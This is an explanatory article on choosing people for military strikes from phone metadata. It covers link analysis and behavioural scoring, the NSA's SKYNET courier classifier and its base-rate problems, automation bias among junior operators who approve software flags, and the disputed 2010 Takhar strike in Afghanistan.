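# Targeting people from phone metadata, and who answers when a junior operator approves the machine's choice

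## From phone records to a strike decision: the data, the software and the people

Metadata targeting means choosing people to capture or kill based wholly or partly on their phone records. Former personnel, leaked documents and press investigations describe the United States doing this in Afghanistan, Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, and Israel doing it in Gaza. Software searches the records for people who seem to belong to an enemy group, and a person then approves or rejects the result. That person is often a junior operator, a low-ranking analyst or officer who had no say in choosing the data or setting the cut-offs. When a strike kills the wrong person, the operator, the commander, the software's makers and the state can each blame someone else. Much of the public evidence comes from anonymous sources, and the armed forces involved dispute a good deal of it.

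### What a phone network records

*Metadata* is information about a communication other than its content, such as who contacted whom, when, for how long and from which device. *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time* (Creţu, Monti and colleagues, 2022) includes a sample log. Each line holds a code for each party, the time, whether it was a call or a text, who started it and how long any call lasted. In the sample, one person receives a text, answers it two minutes later and, 22 minutes after that, calls somebody else for 124 seconds.

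A mobile network also has to locate a phone roughly to deliver calls to it. It can log separate identifiers, one for the SIM card (which carries the subscription) and one for the handset. Either can serve as a *selector*, an identifier that an agency tracks.

An analyst can infer a lot from phone records. Frequent calls point to family, friends and colleagues, and the mast that a phone uses at night suggests where its owner sleeps. Other patterns have more than one possible explanation, and the records alone seldom show which is right. Two phones that pass the same masts at the same hours may belong to two people sharing a car, which analysts call co-travel, or to one person with two phones. Two SIM cards used alternately in one handset may mean that somebody is hiding, or that a family shares one phone.

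Matching a phone number to a name is usually easy, and Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell (2016) called it trivial in *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata*. Creţu and colleagues tested whether they could recognise people from their calling habits alone, which is harder. They took 35 weeks of records from 43,606 subscribers of a mobile carrier, with codes in place of names, and trained a neural network to turn each person's week of contacts into a numerical profile. The training made one person's profiles from different weeks more alike and different people's profiles less alike. The team then took a person's profile from a later week and looked for the nearest match in the earlier data. The nearest match was the right person 52% of the time when the profiles used both the person's own calls and those of their contacts, and 15% when they used only the person's own calls. With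 the contacts' calls included, the figure was still 24% after a gap of 20 weeks.

So a new SIM card may not hide somebody who keeps phoning the same people, which is worrying for privacy. But the best match was wrong nearly half the time, even though the right answer was always among the candidates in the test, so it is a poor basis for an attack.

### Why a phone is not a person

The most detailed public account of the problem comes from an anonymous former drone operator for Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), the US military's special operations headquarters, who spoke to The Intercept (2014). The operator had also worked with the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. Some targets had as many as 16 SIM cards linked to their identity. Others, unaware that they were being tracked, lent their phones to friends, spouses or children. Some Taliban leaders had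 their men mix up all their SIM cards in a bag at meetings and leave with somebody else's. After a strike, the operator said, "we don't know who's behind it, who's holding it."

Better tracking does not solve this problem. The same account describes a device code-named GILGAMESH, which US forces mounted on drones. It imitates a phone mast so that the target's phone connects to it. Schneier's *Everything We Know About How the NSA Tracks People's Physical Location* explains that the drone can repeatedly measure the signal's strength as it circles and work out its distance from the phone each time. The Intercept reported that this could locate the phone to within 30 feet, but the location does not show who is carrying it.

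The former operator said US rules did require at least two sources of intelligence before a strike, but that both often came from NSA data. Two readings of the same SIM card will agree even if the wrong person is carrying it. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions. Caitlin Hayden, a spokesperson for the National Security Council, said that assessments never rested on a single piece of information, but would not say whether strikes ever went ahead without human informants. One anonymous witness cannot establish how often such mistakes happened, but there are ordinary ways for someone other than the owner to end up carrying a phone, so the risk is believable even without the operator's account.

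### Link analysis and behavioural scoring

Software can pick out a suspect from phone records in two ways. *Link analysis* starts from a phone already under suspicion and follows its contacts outwards. Each step is a "hop", so the people its user calls are one hop away, and the people they call are two. *Behavioural scoring* rates every phone by how closely its use resembles that of known group members, and flags those above a *threshold*, even if they have had no contact with a suspect.

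An invented town has five phones. Phone A belongs to a confirmed courier for an armed group. Past couriers, including A's owner, shared three habits: they made more than half of their calls after 10 p.m., kept their phones off for most of the day, and used more than one SIM card in the same handset. The software gives a phone one point for each habit and flags any phone with three points. The link analysis flags any phone that has been in direct contact with A.

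| Phone | Calls this week | Hops from A | Courier habits (of 3) | Flagged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 with B | – | 3 | already known |
| B | 6 with A, 4 with C, 2 with D | 1 | 0 | link analysis |
| C | 4 with B | 2 | 0 | neither |
| D | 2 with B, 3 with E | 2 | 1 | neither |
| E | 3 with D, all after 10 p.m. | 3 | 3 | behavioural scoring |

B is the mechanic repairing the courier's van. E is a nurse who works nights, sleeps through the day and shares a handset with a sister. Neither has anything to do with the group, but each method has flagged one of them for a reason that looks sensible on a screen. An operator checking their files would find six real calls from B to a real courier, and three real habits of E's. The operator would need information from outside the phone records to reject either of them.

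The settings matter as much as the method. With two hops, the link analysis also takes in C and D; with three, it takes in the whole town. In a real network the numbers grow fast. If every phone had 50 contacts and their circles never overlapped, one hop would take in 50 phones, two hops 2,500 and three hops more than 120,000. Stanford News (2016) reported that the US government cut one of its surveillance sweeps from three hops to two so that it would catch fewer people. Lowering a score threshold also takes in more people. With large populations, even a small error rate flags many innocent people, which is the difficulty with SKYNET, a US programme that scored 55 million phones in Pakistan. Real systems can also mix the two methods by counting contact with a suspect as one more habit to score.

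### From collection to strike

Several steps remain between flagging a phone and launching an attack. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) both describe a six-phase cycle, from the commander's guidance to an assessment of the damage. The phases often overlap, and a force short of time can compress them.

Under US doctrine, the joint force commander sets the priorities and the criteria for identifying targets, and decides whether to delegate the power to approve targets, before anyone looks at a particular phone. In NATO operations, the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, approves the broad sets of targets. If software scores people, the score threshold for flagging someone is in effect one of the criteria for identifying targets, whether a commander sets it in an order or an engineer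 sets it in the code. A separate agency, the NSA, collected most of the data in the operations that the former JSOC operator described.

Analysts then build up a file on each candidate, and subordinate commands nominate the ones they want to attack. A junior operator typically confirms or rejects a match at this stage. In NATO's version of the process, intelligence staff then check the quality of the file, and operations staff lead validation, which must confirm that the target fits the commander's aims and the law and that the sources behind it are accurate and credible. The validation board is chaired by the commander or a delegate and includes a legal adviser. On paper, then, others check the evidence after the junior operator. How much these later checks add depends on whether the board sees the raw records or only a note in the file that an analyst confirmed the match.

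Military lawyers only advise commanders, but their advice can determine whether a strike goes ahead. Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force colonel, told Defense Daily that a drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in Kandahar on the night of 7 October 2001, but a military lawyer in Florida stopped the strike because nobody could prove that the four people around Omar were not civilians. Gersten said that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, responded by agreeing figures in advance that a commander could point to.

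Those numbers became the *non-combatant casualty cut-off value*, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needed higher approval. It was 30 in Iraq in 2003 and zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an estimate above the cut-off made the target "sensitive" and sent the decision up the chain of command, in some cases as far as the defense secretary or the president. In practice the limit was flexible. Gersten recalled waking General Lloyd Austin at night to ask for a value of 15, and said Austin agreed every time. The Pentagon says it dropped the cut-off in 2018 because it was neither effective nor useful. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch thought it had at least forced a conversation about how many deaths were acceptable. Gersten's account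 lends some support to both views.

The casualty estimate does not check whether the target has been correctly identified. The 2015 instruction left positive identification mainly to others, so the analyst doing the estimate assumed the target was the right one. If the software has wrongly flagged a nurse as a courier, the analyst counts the nurse's neighbours as possible civilian deaths but treats the nurse as the target. The method also left out people whose presence nobody could predict, such as pedestrians and people in passing cars.

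Final approval belongs to whoever holds what NATO calls *target engagement authority*, which commanders can delegate. NATO also requires positive identification, which it divides into function and location. Tracking a phone can supply the phone's location, though not necessarily the person's. The software has inferred the function, meaning what the person does for the enemy. The crew that fires may know very little about the target's function or location. Brandon Bryant, who operated drone sensors for the US Air Force until 2011, told The Intercept that crews had little idea where their intelligence came from.

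The cycle ends with an assessment, which under NATO doctrine includes tracking civilian casualties. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeter who now advises the Dutch group PAX, told Defense Daily that the US military never checked predicted deaths against actual ones because it had stopped investigating on the ground in 2015. Hayden had earlier said that when there were signs of civilian deaths, analysts drew on a large body of information, including from informants. But if nobody visits the site, a person killed by mistake can stay in the records as a dead fighter, and then the operator doesn't find out about the error and nobody corrects the software.

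### Who makes the decision to shoot

The software described so far is a *decision-support system*, which informs or recommends while a person makes the formal decision. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) defines an *autonomous weapon* as one that can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it. Such a weapon need not involve artificial intelligence, and some definitions cover landmines.

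Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare autonomous weapons with decision-support systems in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Autonomous weapons work only in the phase where the attack happens. Decision-support systems can work in almost any phase, and already help to draw up target lists by looking for people whose patterns of life match those of suspects. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a fighter will attack unless something stops it, whereas the same error in a decision-support system has no effect until a person believes it and acts on it.

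"Shoot/no-shoot", the choice between firing and holding fire, therefore means something different for autonomous weapons than for decision support. With an autonomous weapon, people make the choice in advance and in general terms, by setting the kind of target, the area and the duration. A supervisor may be able to step in, but otherwise the weapon fires. With decision support, nobody fires unless a person acts. The choice is also split among several people: one agrees that this phone's user is a fighter, another approves the attack, and a third releases the weapon, perhaps weeks later. The junior operator who made the first decision may never have thought of it as a decision to shoot.

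A single machine can fall on either side of the line. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air-defence system, in which an operator launches the missile in manual mode and the system launches it by itself in "auto-fire" mode. Either way, the ICRC's position is that the humans using a system, not the system itself, must comply with the law, as it told the United Nations in 2025.

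### Automation bias and "the computer says"

Having a person approve the machine's choice helps only if that person is able and willing to say no. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. Blanchard and Bruun use the researcher Ingvild Bode's definition, in which people place "greater confidence and trust in the outputs of automated systems" than in their own critical thinking. Following a machine that is more reliable than you are is not a bias. But a junior operator may not have been told how often the software is wrong, and so has no way to judge how much to trust it.

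At the extreme, the operator treats the software's output as the decision and the review as a formality. Blanchard and Bruun call such a person a "passive approver". Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional interactive story made with the AI Now Institute, illustrates how this could happen. It combines techniques that its makers say armed forces already use. Software rates a 30-year-old man called Christo at seven out of ten for likely membership of the enemy army, which meets the threshold. The analyst has three minutes. The evidence includes six calls to enemy soldiers, three trips near a base and some social media posts in a dialect that the analyst cannot read, and the duty translator is unavailable. The analyst skips the rest of the file and confirms the score.

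It is hard to say how much of that is bias. An operator with three minutes and no translator could distrust the software completely and still have no grounds for overruling it. Blanchard and Bruun point out that such risks can come from a system's design rather than from human error. The risks can also come from how commanders organise the work around the system. Press accounts of Lavender, the Israeli system that scored people in Gaza, also describe very short reviews.

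Rank and institutional pride also discourage operators from questioning the intelligence. The former JSOC operator told The Intercept about objecting, as a junior member of the team, to intelligence that was rushed or plainly wrong. Superiors usually answered that JSOC would not spend millions of dollars going after someone without being certain it had the right person. Colleagues had a saying about signals intelligence, "SIGINT never lies".

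## SKYNET: scoring 55 million phones in Pakistan

SKYNET was an NSA programme that searched Pakistani phone records for people who travelled and used their phones like al-Qaeda couriers. Most of what the public knows about it comes from two sets of slides that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked. The Intercept (2015) published both, along with an article about a journalist the software had flagged. The more detailed set is the NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), subtitled "Courier Detection via Machine Learning". It includes error rates, so readers can estimate how often the software's flags would have been right.

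The NSA team had an obvious reason to look for couriers when it presented its work in June 2012. US forces had killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan a year earlier, and according to The Intercept, the CIA had found his hiding place by tracking a courier's calling patterns.

### The phones and the features

The team wanted to know whether it could start from "a handful of courier selectors" and find others that "behave similarly". It scored selectors on their behaviour and did not use call chaining, also known as link analysis. The pool was every selector seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan, which came to about 55 million selectors rather than 55 million people.

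The records came in bulk from Pakistan's major phone companies, according to the other set of slides, subtitled "Applying Advanced Cloud-based Behavior Analytics" (The Intercept, *SKYNET*, 2015). It is unclear how the NSA obtained them. The team turned each selector's records into 80 *features*, numbers that summarise how somebody uses a phone. The slides identify only a few, such as the number of different masts a phone had used and the average number of calls it received per day. The known couriers moved between more masts than typical Pakistani users.

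The analytics slides cover a broader programme than the courier experiment, whose detection software was one item on a long list of signals. Analysts could ask who had gone from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month, whom the traveller called on arrival, and who else was nearby. Phones looked suspicious if they only received calls, were often switched off, had their SIM cards swapped repeatedly, or were one or two hops from a suspect. SKYNET as a whole therefore used link analysis, although the courier experiment did not.

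### Learning from seven examples

The team had only seven examples to learn from, each a phone number paired with a SIM card, that the NSA attributed to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leadership. Its first method averaged the known couriers' features and scored every other phone by how close it came to that average. To test the method, the team left out one pair, computed the average from the other six and compared the missing pair's score with those of phones drawn at random from Pakistan. It repeated this for each of the other pairs. This procedure, called leave-one-out cross-validation, is a standard way to test a method when data is scarce.

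The *miss rate* is the share of couriers the software fails to flag, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of everyone else it flags. Raising the threshold cuts false alarms but misses more couriers. When the threshold was set to catch half the couriers, the averaging method also flagged 20% of the random phones, which made it useless for searching a country. Earlier tests had looked better, but the results got much worse once the team compared the couriers with phones that had stayed in the region.

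The team then tried a *random forest*, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a phone's features, such as whether it used more than a certain number of masts. Each tree uses a different random sample of the training data. The share of trees that classify a phone as a courier's can serve as its score. Trained on the known couriers and 100,000 random selectors, the forest still missed half of the couriers but flagged only 0.18% of the random phones.

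To get more examples, the team searched Anchory, evidently a store of NSA intelligence reports, for one office's reports containing the word "courier". It took the mobile numbers from those reports and kept the ones with "interesting" travel patterns. The false-alarm rate fell to 0.008% after the team added these numbers to the training data. But a number in a report about couriers may not belong to a courier. And because the team had chosen the new examples partly for how they travelled, the software would probably become better at finding people who travelled that way.

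The team also ran its software on all 55 million selectors. Nobody knew how many of them belonged to couriers, so the team counted how many of the top-scoring phones the NSA had already *tasked*, meaning selected for surveillance.

| Method | False alarms when half the couriers are missed | Already tasked, top 100 | Already tasked, top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 0.13 | 0.64 |
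| Average of known couriers, all features | 20% | – | – |
| Random forest, known couriers | 0.18% | 1 | 5 |
| Random forest, with numbers from reports added | 0.008% | 6 | 21 |

The analysts took the 21 tasked phones as a sign that they were "on the right track". The result is some evidence of that, since chance alone would have produced fewer than one. But a tasked phone is not necessarily a courier's. According to The Intercept, the visible part of the list includes members of Pakistan's own spy agency and somebody described only as "Sikh Extremist". The random-guessing figure also implies that the NSA had already tasked about one selector in 780, or some 70,000 if that proportion held across the whole pool, which is far more than the number of couriers there could have been.

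### How many flags would be right

A false-alarm rate of 0.008% sounds superb. What an operator looking at a flagged phone needs to know, though, is the *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged phones that really do belong to couriers. The two can be very far apart when the people the software is looking for are rare. (The error rate that the press reported for Lavender, the Israeli system, is a share of the people flagged, so it cannot be compared directly with SKYNET's 0.008%.)

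Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, gives the formula:

positive predictive value = (*r* × *s*) ÷ (*r* × *s* + *n* × *q*)

Here *r* is the number of real couriers, *s* is the share of them that the software flags, *n* is the number of innocent phones it scans, and *q* is the false-alarm rate. The top line is the number of correct flags, and the bottom line is the total number of flags.

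If 1,000 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, catching half of them would give 500 correct flags. At a false-positive rate of 0.008%, the software would also flag about 4,400 other phones, so 500 of 4,900 flags, or about 10%, would be correct. At a rate of 0.18%, it would flag about 99,000 other phones, and only 0.5% of all flags would be correct.

The 1,000 is a guess, since the slides contain no estimate, and the answer depends heavily on it:

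| Real couriers among the 55 million | Correct flags | Share right at 0.18% | Share right at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5% | 53% |

If 1,000 of the phones belong to couriers, a flagged phone is still roughly nine times as likely to belong to an innocent person as to a courier. The software is 6,250 times as likely to flag a courier's phone as an innocent person's (50% against 0.008%), but the odds before the flag were about 55,000 to one against. Pollanen points out that looking only at the 6,250 figure is the prosecutor's fallacy, the courtroom mistake of treating a rare match as near-certain guilt. For nine flags in ten to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in a million, some 80 times lower than the NSA's best figure.

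In practice, analysts might have looked only at the few hundred highest scores. A stricter threshold would normally make each flag more reliable but miss more couriers. The test sample was too small to measure how much more reliable. The top 500 out of 55 million is one phone in 110,000, and the sample had 100,000 phones, so on average less than one innocent phone in it would have scored that high. Even the 0.008% figure is based on about eight phones. The catch rate is even less certain. If the software found four of the seven courier pairs, the usual 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate is about 18% to 90%.

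Press accounts have gotten many of these details wrong. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* describes the software as rating each user's "likelihood of being a terrorist", but the score measured resemblance to a few couriers, and a person with a very high score could still be more likely innocent than not. SiliconANGLE (2016) reported that the NSA had tested whether the system could identify a known terrorist and that it apparently could, but it missed about half. A summary of Yuval Noah Harari's book *Nexus* in The News International includes social media posts among the data, but neither set of slides lists any. The Intercept's own article refers to 55 million phone records, but the figure counts selectors, each of which could have generated many records.

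Another easy mistake is to multiply 0.008% by Pakistan's whole population at the time, roughly 190 million people, instead of by the 55 million phones scored. This gives about 15,000 false flags, more than three times the number that the slides support.

### Ahmad Zaidan, a journalist who looked like a courier

The team illustrated its findings with the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore. It probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide gives his name, employer and terrorism watch list number, and labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood. Zaidan told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either. The NSA declined to explain the label.

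SKYNET probably did not put Zaidan on the watch list. As The Intercept's reporters pointed out, his existing number suggests the government already had a file on him. The slides contain no evidence for the label, so nobody outside the government can judge how good that file was.

Zaidan's work as a journalist probably explains why the software scored him so highly. He had interviewed bin Laden several times and received his taped messages for broadcast. To meet militants, he had to travel where they travelled and talk to people who were trying not to be found. In The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), Zaidan described journalists as "some sort of go-between" for parties that don't talk to each other. A courier does much the same, and it would be hard to tell the two apart from phone records. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2015) objected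 that treating newsgathering as evidence of terrorism would deter reporters in Pakistan, where they routinely interview militants.

Files from bin Laden's compound, quoted in The Intercept's first article, offer some evidence of how al-Qaeda saw Zaidan. In them, bin Laden tells deputies to keep out of the details of how Zaidan made a documentary, and worries that somebody might be tracking Zaidan without his knowledge. Bin Laden seems to treat Zaidan as a useful outsider, which fits Zaidan's denial. The files also show why an intelligence agency might want to follow Zaidan's phone, since it could have led to bin Laden. That is a reason to watch a journalist's contacts, but it does not make the journalist a member of al-Qaeda.

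Checking the phone records more carefully would not have helped an operator here, because the journeys and calls were presumably real. Zaidan's job explained them, and he said that he published every interview, so an analyst could have compared the trips with the broadcasts. The analysts knew about his job, because it is on the slide, but they still presented him as a member of al-Qaeda. They may have had other evidence that has never been made public. If they didn't, they presented him as a member despite knowing the innocent explanation.

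Zaidan also saw a double standard, and asked why nobody suspected Western reporters such as Peter Bergen and Robert Fisk for meeting bin Laden. Bergen, who had interviewed bin Laden in 1997, told The Intercept that any journalist who spent time with al-Qaeda would be suspect by such a standard. The experiment's design gives Zaidan's complaint some support, because it covered only phones that had stayed in Pakistan and Afghanistan. A correspondent who flew in with a phone from London would probably never have received a score.

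False alarms also fall more heavily on some innocent people than on others. Pollanen gives an invented example of two neighbourhoods, each with 100,000 innocent people. The system checks 100 indicators and flags anyone who matches at least three. People in one neighbourhood have a 0.5% chance of matching any given indicator, and people in the other have a 2% chance because the authorities watch it more closely. The first neighbourhood produces about 1,400 false alerts and the second about 32,300, so a fourfold difference in the chance of matching each indicator leads to a 23-fold difference in false alerts.

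SKYNET's random forest did not simply count matches, so those numbers do not apply to it, but occupations could have the same effect. The 0.008% is an average over randomly chosen phones, and most of their owners had no reason to keep travelling between Peshawar and Lahore. The chance of a false flag could have been much higher for lorry drivers, traders and reporters who did.

### Patrick Ball's criticism of the test

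The best-known critic of the experiment is Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which produces statistics on human rights abuses. Ball told Ars Technica in 2016 that there were too few known terrorists to train and test the software. According to Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, he added that if the NSA had trained and tested on the same records, its assessment was "completely bullsh*t". He told SC Magazine, more mildly, that the random forest was a good algorithm, but that the training data was insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation inadequate.

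Many retellings drop the "if", but it matters. The condition was not met for the seven known couriers, because the team left each phone-and-SIM pair out of the training data before scoring it. That was the right procedure, but it may not have been enough. The slides give the number of pairs, not the number of people who used them. One chart lists the couriers' selectors under "local comms" and "remote comms", which may mean that the same people used different phones for different purposes. If two pairs belonged to one person, or to two people who travelled together, leaving one out would still have left a near-copy in the training data.

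It is also unclear whether the team used different innocent phones for training and testing. The slides refer to 100,000 random selectors in training and 100,000 in testing, and these could be the same ones. A random forest tends to fit its training examples very closely, so it would seldom flag a phone it had been trained on as a non-courier. If the two sets overlapped, the real false-alarm rate could be much higher than 0.008%, and Ball's harsher verdict would apply.

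The count of tasked phones has a similar weakness. It rose from 5 to 21 in the top 500 after the team added numbers from intelligence reports to the training data. The NSA had probably already tasked many of those numbers. Unless the team removed them before ranking the 55 million phones, the 21 may include phones that the software was trained on.

One flaw in the test could have made the NSA's results look worse than they were. The team assumed that none of the random phones belonged to couriers. If there were 1,000 couriers in the country, a sample of 100,000 phones would contain about two, and the team would have counted flagging them as mistakes. With only eight or so false alarms in total, two fewer could noticeably lower the error rate. Even with that correction, the test would still have just seven known examples.

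### Did the scores lead to strikes?

The Ars Technica article that quoted Ball had the headline "The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people". It opened with a remark by Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA, that "we kill people based on metadata". Putting the remark under that headline made it look as if Hayden had been talking about SKYNET.

Hayden was answering a different question, in a debate about the NSA's surveillance, including its collection of Americans' phone records. *Experts discuss issues of privacy and security* (Jeffery, 2014) reported that he debated the law professor David Cole at Johns Hopkins University on 1 April 2014. According to Just Security's *Video Clip of Former Director of NSA and CIA*, Cole had just quoted Stewart Baker, once the NSA's top lawyer, saying that with enough metadata "you don't really need content". ABC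 News' *Ex-NSA Chief* (2014) reported that Hayden called that description "absolutely correct" and said, "We kill people based on metadata." He immediately added, "But that's not what we do with this metadata." By "this metadata" he apparently meant the American records, which he said the NSA kept in a "lockbox" and did not use to map people's social networks or patterns of behaviour.

The qualification applies only to Americans. SKYNET did to Pakistani phone users much of what Hayden said the NSA did not do at home. But Hayden had left the CIA in 2009, three years before the courier slides, and he did not mention SKYNET. His remark is good evidence that the United States used metadata in killing people, but not that a high SKYNET score got anyone killed.

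Martin Robbins, writing in The Guardian, made the main reply to the Ars Technica article. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* reports that Robbins questioned whether and how SKYNET's results had fed into targeting decisions. Gerwitz (2016), in *Bureaucratic Agency*, welcomed the reply as a correction to a sensational headline and noted its point that the NSA's approach was fairly normal for this kind of sifting. *Probabilistic mistakes kill (possibly many innocents)* (2016), a column in The Reasoner, accuses the NSA of an elementary error about base rates but concedes that the slides may be one very incomplete fragment of the story.

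The slides mostly support Robbins. The team called its results "preliminary" and wrote that much work remained. It reported finding "many untasked selectors with interesting travel patterns", and the natural next step with an untasked selector is to put it under surveillance. A tool that is wrong nine times in ten can still be useful for that, because it narrows 55 million phones to a few thousand, but the same error rate would be indefensible in a list of people to kill. Jim Treinen, a security researcher at ProtectWise, told SC Magazine that the algorithm was probably advisory and that human analysts made the final decisions, "or at least I would hope so".

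The analytics slides include a "human in the loop", whose job was to evaluate the software's travel reports, add value and set priorities. The listed questions for that person ask whether phones regularly met at the destination and whether a travelling companion's phone had made any calls. Those checks might expose a coincidence, but they would not have shown that Zaidan was innocent, because they use the same phone records that produced the score. Analysts may have brought in informants or intercepted conversations later, but the slides do not describe that stage for any phone. US forces attacked people they had located by SIM card, as in the disputed Takhar strike of 2010, but neither set of slides connects such an attack with a SKYNET score.

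Zaidan sued the US government, arguing that his SKYNET score had put him on a list of people it might kill. "If you are Al Qaeda, it means they can eliminate you," he had told The Intercept. In 2018 a federal judge ruled that he had no standing to sue, because the link between the SKYNET list and the kill list was speculation and he had not alleged that the United States had attacked anyone on the SKYNET list. The judge let part of the case proceed for Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who said he had narrowly survived five strikes in Syria. But the government then argued that disclosing the information would endanger national security, and the court dismissed Kareem's claim too, according to SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET*. The NSA did not respond when SPYSCAPE asked whether it still used the programme.

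## The Takhar strike of 2010: a disputed identification by phone

On 2 September 2010, US aircraft attacked a convoy in Takhar, a province in northern Afghanistan. The military said the strike had killed Muhammad Amin, a Taliban leader. In *The Takhar attack*, a study for the Afghanistan Analysts Network (AAN), a research group, Clark (2011) concluded that it had killed Zabet Amanullah, who was campaigning in the parliamentary elections, and that Amin was alive in Pakistan. The dispute is over who was using one SIM card. SKYNET used a learning algorithm to score phones in Pakistan, but in the published accounts, no such algorithm scored Amanullah's phone. Analysts followed calls from one phone to another and decided for themselves who was using the card. They then trusted the technical data over what Afghans told them, which shows that people can defer to such data even when no AI is involved.

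### The attack and the first accounts

ISAF, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, announced the strike the same day. It described the target as a senior member of the Islamic Movement of Uzbekistan, an al-Qaeda affiliate, and as the Taliban's deputy shadow governor for Takhar, a post in the insurgents' parallel administration. The Long War Journal's *Uzbek terror commander serving as Taliban shadow governor killed by US special* (2010) reported ISAF's estimate that eight to twelve insurgents were killed or wounded. It also quoted a provincial spokesman, who said the strike had killed ten election workers and wounded a candidate for parliament.

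Ihsanullah, a schoolteacher who survived, described the attack in *Kill/Capture*, a documentary for the American broadcaster PBS (Grey and Edge, 2011). Two explosions destroyed one of the convoy's six vehicles, and helicopters then fired at the survivors. The most prominent of the dead was Amanullah, the uncle and election agent of the wounded candidate, Abdul Wahid Khorasani.

US officials confirmed to Grey and Edge that Amanullah was the man they had meant to hit. Both sides therefore agree that the aircraft killed him, but they dispute who he was.

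### How one man's phone became another's

Clark could trace the intelligence because senior officers in the Special Forces unit behind the attack agreed to discuss it. emptywheel's *Killing Democracy with Bad Intelligence* (2011), a blog post, quotes the main passages. Information from a detainee in US custody first led the unit to the detainee's relative, Muhammad Amin, and to the conclusion that Amin was the deputy shadow governor. The unit then monitored mobile phones to map a cluster of people connected with the Taliban and the Uzbek group. Amin had been calling numbers in Kabul.

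So far this was ordinary link analysis, and the users of those Kabul numbers were one hop from a suspect. But the analysts came to believe that somebody had passed the SIM card for one of the numbers to Amin. The person using it went by the name Zabet Amanullah, which they took to be Amin's alias. They now treated this contact as the suspect himself, and recorded everything the phone's user did afterwards as something Amin had done.

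The officers said the user had begun to "self-identify" as Amanullah, which suggests that they had some of the content of the calls and not just metadata. It didn't help them, because a man using a false name and a man using his own name sound the same on the phone. Most of the other clues were equally ambiguous:

| What could be observed | If Amin had taken over the SIM card | If Amanullah had kept it |
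|---|---|---|
| Amin had called the number | Amin was calling its previous user | Amin was calling Amanullah |
| The user gave the name Zabet Amanullah | An alias | His real name |
| The phone was in rural Takhar | A commander moving around his province | An election agent on the campaign trail |
| Amanullah appeared in the local media | Hard to explain | Expected |
| Amin and Amanullah spoke to each other by phone | Impossible | Unsurprising |

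Only the last two rows distinguish between the explanations. Amin later said that he and Amanullah had such a call about two days before the strike, in which Amanullah explained whom he was backing in the election and why. If Amanullah used the phone that the unit was tracking, the unit should have had a record of the call. But an analyst would have had to recognise the other speaker as Amin to understand what the call meant.

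A change of user should also have left traces in the phone records. The SIM card would probably have turned up in a different handset, and the numbers called from it would have changed. Somebody could have handed over the handset too, but Amin is unlikely to have kept calling Amanullah's friends and family. If the unit checked for these traces, it has never published the result.

Clark told Grey and Edge that it was unclear whether the analysts had mixed up names or phone numbers. Three years later, Clark (2014) wrote in *The Takhar Case* that the mix-up was over phone numbers and that JSOC had attributed Amanullah's SIM card to the Taliban commander.

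### The evidence for two men

Clark compiled a biography of each man. Amanullah had been a Taliban commander but laid down his arms in 2001. According to emptywheel, he had worked in human rights and survived three rounds of imprisonment and torture. Before the strike he was living openly in Kabul. In a reply to ISAF, which Foust (2011) quotes in *Pretty Unreal*, AAN said that Amin came from a well-known family in Takhar and really was the deputy shadow governor. In May 2011 he was still an active Taliban commander.

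The strongest evidence came from Michael Semple, a former UN official then at Harvard, who had worked in the region for 20 years. Semple tracked Amin down and interviewed him in Pakistan after the strike. "He's flesh and blood," Semple told Grey and Edge. Amin said he had seen his name in the news and realised the attack had been meant for him.

A Taliban commander might have lied about his identity, or sent somebody else. Clark therefore checked what the man said about himself against biographical details from the Special Forces and against two other independent sources. An impostor would have had to match the military's own information about Amin.

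One early report, excerpted by Columbia Journalism Review, fits the military's version better. In it, the district chief of Rustaq, where the strike took place, described Amanullah as a former jihadist commander who had recently returned from a long trip to Pakistan. ISAF had said that its target came from Pakistan that spring. The match may have reassured the analysts, but a trip to Pakistan is weak evidence that someone held a Taliban office. Khorasani insisted that Amanullah was his relative and supporter, not a terrorist.

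### Why the military stood by the identification

After Clark's report came out, *Murky Identities and Ties Hinder NATO's Hunt for Afghan Insurgents, Report Says* (2011), in The New York Times, gave the military's reasons for its identification, as explained by a NATO spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel John Dorrian. He said that coalition forces had tracked the target for nearly six months and that several forms of intelligence confirmed they had the right person. The evidence he cited included confirmation from a family member and further intelligence that Amin had acted as a shadow governor. Clark also thought that Amin was a shadow governor, but she disputed that he was the man using Amanullah's phone. Dorrian's examples, as the newspaper reported them, don't settle that question.

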